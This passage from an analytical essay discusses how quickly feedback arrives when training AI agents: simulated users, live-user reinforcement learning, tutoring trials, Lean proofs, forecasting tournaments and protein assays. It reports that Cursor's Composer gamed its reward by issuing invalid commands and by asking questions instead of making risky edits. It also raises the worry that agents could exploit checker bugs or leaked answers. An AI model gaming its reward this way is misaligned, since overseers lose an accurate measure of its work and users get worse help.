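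τ-bench's own verifier gives a pass if the final database matches the expected one. People considered 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. The verifier isn't always the one at fault. A customer who gets a refund that the shop's rules forbid may be delighted, and customers can't see the database. Other researchers have also found errors in τ-bench's tasks and scoring. Zhou and colleagues' raters were members of the public, so their ratings don't show how well a model judge would agree with an accountant or a doctor.

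For training, the kind of error matters as much as its size. A judge that adds one point to every score does no harm when training compares attempts at the same task, because the extra point cancels out. Random errors only make training less efficient. If a judge reverses a verdict with probability e, the measured difference between two policies shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e, so the trainer needs about

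1 / (1 − 2e)²

times as many attempts to detect it. With one verdict in five reversed, that is 2.8 times as many, which is affordable in a sandbox. Consistent errors are more dangerous, because more training teaches the policy to exploit them. Experts therefore have to keep rechecking samples as the policy changes.

### Customers, colleagues and pupils

When people take part in a task, every attempt uses their time. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) expected participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four customer-service conversations. At that rate, 100,000 conversations would take about 16,000 hours of people's time. Bean and colleagues spent nearly eight weeks collecting their 2,400 responses.

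A trainer also can't try two explanations on the same customer from the same starting point, because the customer will remember the first one. Using a second customer avoids this, but the two people will differ in patience, knowledge and mood.

Trainers therefore use simulated users. A language model receives a goal, such as exchanging a pair of shoes, and writes the user's messages. It replies within seconds, and a trainer can copy and restore it like any other program. But like a physics simulator, it has a sim-to-real gap, because it doesn't behave exactly as real users do.

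Zhou and colleagues measured this gap by running GPT-5.2 as the agent on the same 165 tasks with people and with 31 simulated users. People wrote short messages 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o playing a customer. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages and people in 15%. Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a person might just ask for help with a return. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes the same habit and notes that the agent then doesn't have to ask for the information, which the task was meant to test.

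Telling a model to act more like a person does not reliably make it do so. In a small test on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues gave a simulated user instructions based on their findings. Some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index.

Simulated users can also make a task look too hard. Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 shopping tasks based on how often a GPT-4o agent had completed them in five runs with simulated users, then repeated them with people. With US participants, the agent sometimes completed tasks it had never completed in simulation, but did worse than in simulation on moderately difficult tasks. Part of this difference may be chance, since an agent that sometimes completes a task can still fail it five times in a row.

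Simulated success rates were off by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent also succeeded less often with AAVE speakers, in 39.4% of conversations compared with 50.6% for Standard American English speakers. An agent trained only with these simulated users would probably get too little practice with the people it already served worst.

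Bean and colleagues tested medical advice from three 2024 models with 1,298 people in the UK, some of whom used other sources instead. Given the full scenario, the models on their own named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people who consulted them did so in fewer than 34.5%. Simulated patients did much better than people, and they did poorly on different scenarios.

| Measure | With people | With simulated users |
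|---|---|---|
| Customer-service tasks completed (Zhou and colleagues) | 63.6% | Up to 77.8% |
| Hardest shopping tasks completed (Seshadri and colleagues, US participants) | 30.8% | 0% |
| Moderately difficult shopping tasks completed (Seshadri and colleagues, US participants) | 39.0% | 60% |
| Relevant medical condition named (Bean and colleagues) | Under 34.5% | 60.7% |

In 16 of the 30 medical transcripts that the team read closely, the person's first message left out necessary information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of all conversations, but usually alongside wrong ones, and people often failed to pick it out. Newer models may do better, but their results still depend on what the patient tells them and does with the answer.

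### Training with a simulated user

Suh and colleagues tested whether an unrealistic simulated user also makes training worse, which these comparisons don't show. They trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users, keeping the judges and the training method the same. One simulated user was a language model told to play a person. Another was the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

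Training with the role-playing model raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when the model judges rated its conversations with that same simulated user. The team then asked 283 people to write blog posts, stories or personal statements with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn. They preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic user to the untrained one 58.1% of the time.

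Since both assistants had the same judges, the difference must come from the simulated users. A larger model trained on people's messages produced a clearly better assistant, but a larger role-playing model did not. On WildBench, the choice of simulated user mattered most for creative writing, where success depends on what the user wants. It made no clear difference for mathematics or coding, where there is usually a right answer.

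Testing an assistant with an unfamiliar simulated user can reveal this problem without recruiting anyone. The assistant trained with the role-playing model scored 72.9 when it talked to the more realistic user, compared with 82.5 for the assistant trained with that user. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports a similar test with nine unfamiliar simulated users. Agents trained with a simulated user based on human conversations did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user. This is weaker evidence than a test with people, because all nine simulated users may share the same unrealistic habits.

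A simulated user trained on recorded conversations is also limited by those recordings. Suh and colleagues used conversations from 2023 and 2024 with older OpenAI models, so someone may have to collect new conversations as assistants change.

### Learning from live users

A company with many customers can learn from them directly. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor does this with its coding model, Composer. They consider programming easier to simulate accurately than robotics, but find the user much harder to simulate than the computer.

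Programmers' requests are often brief. The typical description was 390 characters long in tasks that Cursor took from its own engineers' work, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public coding tests. The agent has to work out the missing details from the code or error logs, or ask for them.

Cursor puts a version of the model into its product and records how users react, such as whether they keep an edit or complain. It converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it for new faults and releases it. Users usually react within an hour of an edit, and the whole cycle takes about five hours. At that pace, 500 successive updates would take about 104 days.

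In a comparison between versions, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy and each update needs a large batch of interactions. A company with a few hundred customers would have to wait much longer to collect that many interactions.

Composer also found ways to exploit the signal. Cursor originally discarded attempts that contained an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failing. It also started asking questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected both reward rules, but users had already worked with the affected versions.

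Some faults produce no reaction within five hours. A programmer may keep an edit without reading it, or approve code with a security hole that someone discovers a year later. A user may give up and switch to another product without complaining. Kept edits, approvals and complaints are useful signals, but they measure whether people accept the work now, which can differ from whether it turns out well.

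Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks and users return only every few hours. They also expect it to become clearer, because the user will judge a finished result rather than a single edit.

### When the result is a change in people's lives

An AI tutor can explain fractions in a minute, but finding out whether the pupil has learned them takes longer. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone. Within each school and year group, the researchers randomly chose half of the mathematics classes to use the Gemini tutor. Teachers in those classes planned lessons around it, and pupils worked with it in pairs for about half of their weekly lessons.

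After eight weeks of use, pupils in the tutor classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the others, enough to move a typical pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate.

Teaching accounted for only part of the delay. The first lessons took place on October 6, 2025, and the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of trials, lists December 10 as the end of data collection. The report is dated May 15, 2026, more than seven months after the first lesson. Google also replaced the model during the trial, so the result reflects a mixture of two versions.

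The pupils and the tutor exchanged 113,344 messages, but the trial's main result is a single comparison between 24 classes with the tutor and 24 without. To find out whether a new version was better by 0.05 standard deviations, Google would need to narrow the margin of error from 0.23 to 0.05. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of classes, so this would take about 21 times as many, or roughly 1,000. They could all take part at once, but the trial would still last eight weeks.

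Liu, Sweet and colleagues found the opposite effect at the University of Maryland in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance and Engagement*. Their trial covered 2,379 students and 30 instructors in autumn 2025, and they released the results in October 2026. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the university's provost asked for the study before offering the tutor to all 40,000 students.

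In sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker statistical support. Students with access also took part much less in online activities such as discussions and quizzes.

The cause of the drop is hard to identify. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever used the tutor. If it affected only those students, their grades would have had to fall by nearly two standard deviations to lower the overall average by 0.29 standard deviations, which is implausible. Some other difference between the classes may be responsible. Slow feedback can therefore also be unclear, and settling the question would take at least another term.

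The way instructors introduce a tutor may matter as much as the model. In Sierra Leone, where teachers built lessons around the tutor, 69% of pupils in the tutor classes used it for at least 12 hours. At Maryland, only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards answers rather than give them directly. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations from AI tools that instructors designed for their own classes. The gain was mostly measured in supervised exams on paper.

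A sandbox could not have supplied these results. A trainer can restore the tutor's program and replay its messages, but the snapshot doesn't include real pupils, who may forget a lesson, skip a quiz or stop emailing the instructor. A simulated pupil might reproduce such behaviour if researchers already knew how real pupils respond to the tutor, but the trials were run to find that out.

Faster measurements can be misleading. In Sierra Leone, 76.4% of the tutor's messages asked guiding questions and only 2.1% gave solutions directly. A model judge could check this within seconds, but the check wouldn't measure whether students learned. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which students did better on exercises while they had AI help and worse later without it. A tutor rewarded for correct exercises could therefore learn to help in ways that make students do worse on their own.

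Feedback on a robot's attempt arrives much sooner than feedback on a tutor. If the cube-moving arm worked without pause for eight weeks, it could make about 100,000 attempts, with the result of each available in under a minute. If every update to a tutor had to wait for an eight-week trial, ten updates would take 80 weeks of teaching, plus time for school holidays and marking.

Researchers can avoid setting up a new trial for each model by adding models to an existing one. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigns students preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and adds new AI tutors as they become available. It found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring. Adding tutors to a continuing study shortens the preparation, but testing each one still requires students who have not yet learned the material, and time to teach them.

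## Does a new kind of problem bring slow feedback?

Novelty slows feedback only when it takes away the means of checking an answer. The tutoring trials took months partly because nobody knew beforehand how pupils would respond. An equation may have no known solution, but anyone can check a proposed one by substituting it. A forecast of next year's election can't be checked yet, because the result doesn't exist and nobody can build an answer key or a reliable simulator for it.

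### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Every step of a proof must follow from axioms, definitions or earlier results by a fixed set of rules. A small program called the kernel checks the steps and rejects the proof if any of them breaks a rule. This check requires no answer key and works the same way however long the problem has been open.

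Checking a proof in Lean usually takes little time. De Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that one checker processes all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. When a proof fails, Lean also shows where, so an agent can correct a single step without waiting for a result on the whole attempt.

Checking even an enormous proof takes little time compared with how long the problem has been open. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about a function that encodes the prime numbers, had been open since 1859. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a 17-million-line Lean proof that he had found with Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. A team at Anthropic soon rewrote the proof in about 76,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude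 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six checkers accepted the shorter version in five hours.

Finding the proof took far longer than checking it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites an account of months of repeated work guided by an expert. But many open problems need much shorter attempts. On October 6, OpenAI released papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report an average of about three hours of computing per result. So an attempt at a decades-old problem can take less time than an attempt at building a software project.

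### What people still have to check

A checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so someone has to make sure that the statement is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version that doesn't exclude zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that version. A mistake that makes the statement much easier than the real problem is more dangerous in training, because an agent could be rewarded for proving it.

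Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Other statements take much more work to vet. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had found nobody who claimed to have carefully checked all the important ones. OpenAI supplied Lean code with 290 of its results. In about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did.

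This work adds little delay to training if people do it in advance, because every later attempt can reuse a correct statement, just as attempts at program repair reuse fault reports and tests.

The checker can also have bugs. AI systems found several in Lean's kernel in 2026, and some people worried that an agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an agent do this unless asked to. Lean's developers recommend running several independently written checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to appear in all of them. Breitner also built a checker with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false result. These safeguards make Lean much harder to cheat than most test suites. By comparison, three of OpenAI's papers without Lean code had to be withdrawn because of a sign error.

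### Solved problems and understanding

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems and people working closely with them solved dozens of open problems in the last few months of 2026. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's October release included results on 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models had ranked highest. Only 78 of the release's 372 results (21%) were counterexamples, so AI was doing more than searching for exceptions to other people's conjectures.

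These results show that a problem can be new, hard and old without making feedback slow. They can't show how much of the progress came from quick checking. Mathematics also has a large written literature to learn from, and only 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean certificate.

A quick check is also little use to a learner that almost never succeeds. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, contains 68 problems that were still open in August 2026 and requires a proof or disproof of each in Lean. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). An agent that practised only on this set would get its results quickly, but almost all of them would be failures. A trainer would have to add easier problems or give credit for intermediate results.

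Many mathematicians object that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026) describes the old way of working as spending hours on examples and failed lemmas until the subject became clear. Now someone can send a problem to a model and wait an hour or two. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* protests an event where participants solve research problems by prompting AI. It says that mathematicians also explain their methods and train students.

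No proof checker scores any of this. Lean returns the same result for the 17-million-line proof and the 76,000-line one, though people may find the shorter one easier to study. Two days after the original release, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but doesn't fully prove any of them. People have to read an explanation and use its ideas to find out whether it works, so feedback in this part of mathematics is slow, as it is in teaching.

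### Questions whose answers do not exist yet

A question about next year can't be resolved until next year, no matter how many computers are working on it. If each round of questions takes three months to resolve, 500 successive updates would take 125 years.

Asking more questions at once adds less information than it seems to, because one war or recession can affect hundreds of answers. If a forecaster's results on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions are worth about

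n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.05, a thousand questions are worth about 20.

Trainers can avoid the wait by using past questions. A typical question on the forecasting website Metaculus asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. After the quarter ends, a trainer can give a model only the information that was available in early January, ask for a forecast and score it immediately. The model can then practise on the question as often as on a coding task.

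This works only if knowledge of the outcome doesn't leak into the forecast. The model may have read about the result during pretraining, so the question has to resolve after the model's training data ends. That means fewer old questions can be used with newer models. A search tool can also reveal the answer, for example by returning a January article that its publisher updated in April, or one with April headlines beside it. More subtly, the choice of questions can leak the outcome, because someone writing questions afterwards is more likely to ask whether a small bank would fail if that bank did fail.

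A few leaked answers can raise a forecaster's score more than better judgement does. Suppose the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. For events that happen 70% of the time, correcting a forecast from 60% to 70% gains about 2 points per question on average. Knowing the answer gains another 61. If one answer in ten leaks, the average rises by about 6 points, roughly three times the gain from better judgement. Training would then reward the model for spotting leaks, a skill that is useless when nobody knows the answer.

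### The Metaculus tournaments

Live tournaments prevent this kind of leakage because their questions are about events that haven't happened yet. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, and hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. On a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the professional team's. A negative score means that the bots did worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores so far.

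| Tournament | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In spring 2025, the professionals' lead was roughly like giving the actual outcome a 61% chance when the bots gave it 50%. By summer 2026, the lead had shrunk to 0.26 points, which is like the professionals giving it 50.1% when the bots gave it 50%.

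The latest gap is far too small to show which team was better (p = 0.935). A tournament would need roughly 600 times as many questions to detect a true difference of that size. So even when every question has an answer, it can take years to find out whether a small change to a bot helped. The large improvement since spring 2025 is much clearer.

The gain also came after very few rounds of new feedback. Metaculus held only one other bot tournament between spring 2025 and spring 2026. Developers could test their bots on other questions in the meantime, but they couldn't have made hundreds of successive improvements, each based on new three-month results. Most of the gain must have come from something other than these rounds of feedback.

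Better general models are one likely source of progress where feedback is slow. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) writes that in 2025 he doubted language models were suited to forecasting, partly because they seemed poor at producing new insights. He changed his mind after they began solving open mathematics problems and reasoning through questions as skilled forecasters do. If he is right, skills learned where feedback is fast can carry over to areas where it is slow. He has been working with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he is not neutral.

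The software around the model matters too. Metaculus enters its own bots, which have used nearly the same prompt since 2024 with different models. In every earlier tournament that Metaculus lists, at least one of these bots finished in the top ten, but none did in spring 2026. Other developers had evidently found better ways to use models. The winning bot ran several searches in parallel and combined repeated forecasts. In an earlier round, developers told Metaculus that it helped to read a bot's reasoning on past questions and adjust its instructions. This makes some use of old results without retraining the model.

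The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* offers similar evidence, comparing AI with people who have an outstanding forecasting record. But *The copier line*, a critique of ForecastBench, found that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they were shown, and none clearly did better. A bot can score well on questions that show a market price by staying close to that price, which other people have already worked out.

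The tournaments also cover questions that are fairly easy to forecast. The spring questions resolved within months, and many had close precedents. For example, Tesla reports deliveries every quarter, so a forecaster can start from earlier figures. Good results on such questions are weak evidence that a forecaster can predict a new kind of financial crisis or the effects of a policy over ten years. Live feedback on a ten-year forecast takes ten years, and past examples may be too few or too different to train on.

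### When the test is in a laboratory

Protein design combines fast digital work with a physical test. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, models designed small proteins to attach to a target protein. For one target, the model suggested how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore suitable shapes. It could revise a design repeatedly on the computer, but only a laboratory test, called an assay, could show whether the real protein would bind.

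GPT-6.2 worked out the shapes, and specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The protein company Onava then made and tested 322 designs for five targets, and only 35 (10.9%) bound. The models had selected all 322, so about nine in ten of their choices failed. The selection may still have been very useful if only one in a thousand unselected designs would have bound, but OpenAI would have had to test the rejected designs to show this.

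Success also varied between targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists 18 successful designs for one target and only one for another. If Onava tested the same number of designs for each target, about 28% succeeded for the first and under 2% for the second. A learner would get plenty of useful comparisons from the easier target and almost none from the harder one.

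Designs that started from existing antibodies did much better. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, 128 of 182 (70%) redesigned sequences for small antibodies bound to their target. The same report gives 19% as the success rate in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. That was a separate experiment, so the gap between 19% and 10.9% may partly reflect different conditions.

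An assay has some of the advantages of software. A laboratory can test hundreds of proteins at once, and a failed design doesn't damage the next one. But each protein uses materials, and a bigger batch doesn't shorten the wait for results.

A computed score arrives much sooner than an assay result. On MotifBench, which tests whether a designed protein keeps a required structural feature, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. But a model trained only on such a score could produce designs that score well and fail in the lab, much as a robot trained in an imperfect simulator can fail in the real world. Occasional assays can show whether the score still predicts binding as the designs become less familiar.

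Binding is an early sign that a protein might work as a drug. A useful drug must also be stable, avoid binding to other proteins, have the right effect in the body and be safe. Tests of these properties come later and take longer, and a protein that binds well can fail any of them.

### Judging a research direction

Researchers also have to decide which problems deserve years of work, and the value of that choice depends on what others later do with the results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for the results OpenAI released in October, but he had no doubt that some of the ideas would prove useful if mathematicians came to understand them. A checker can verify the proofs within hours, but it can't measure their eventual value.

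It can't help choose the problems either. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) points out that anyone can invent an open problem, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but most such problems lead to no further insight. He worries that AI is using up the supply of fruitful ones. An agent rewarded only for the number of theorems it proved would have no reason to prefer a fruitful problem to a pointless one.

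Expert opinion can provide one early signal within days. One of OpenAI's October papers ruled out zeros of the Riemann zeta function from part of the region where they might have been. Leech and colleagues quote a number theorist who called this a very strong intermediate result. Six weeks later, Alpöge proved that all those zeros lie on a single line, which made the October theorem a special case. The expert had probably judged the theorem's difficulty correctly, but nobody could have told from its proof how soon a stronger result would replace it. The October paper's methods may still turn out to be valuable.

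Use by other researchers is better evidence, but it takes longer and AI can inflate it. Leech and colleagues found a follow-up to that paper within four days, and four more papers that cited it, all four from the same OpenAI release. When a system can write hundreds of papers in a week, citation counts are weak evidence unless the people or systems citing the work chose it independently.

Counts of discoveries have a similar weakness. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) calls the rate at which people solve listed problems a crude measure of progress in mathematics. It also reports that the number of known software security flaws has grown much faster than the number attackers have exploited. Many of the newly found flaws may matter less, although some may have escaped exploitation because someone found and fixed them first.

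Researchers could test an early signal on old cases. They could give a model the papers available in 2010, ask which directions looked promising, and compare its answers with what happened by 2025. But a current model was probably trained on the later papers. Training a new one only on text from before 2010 would prevent this, but would leave much less training data. The historical record is also incomplete, because a direction that everyone abandoned in 2011 might have succeeded with another five years of work.

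A weak signal can still help in choosing between many ideas. Suppose an idea's early score has a correlation of 0.3 with its eventual value, and both are normally distributed. The highest-scoring of 100 ideas will, on average, be about 0.75 standard deviations more valuable than one chosen at random. This advantage disappears if agents learn to raise the score without improving the ideas. To notice that, a lab would have to fund some low-scoring ideas too and wait to see how they turn out.
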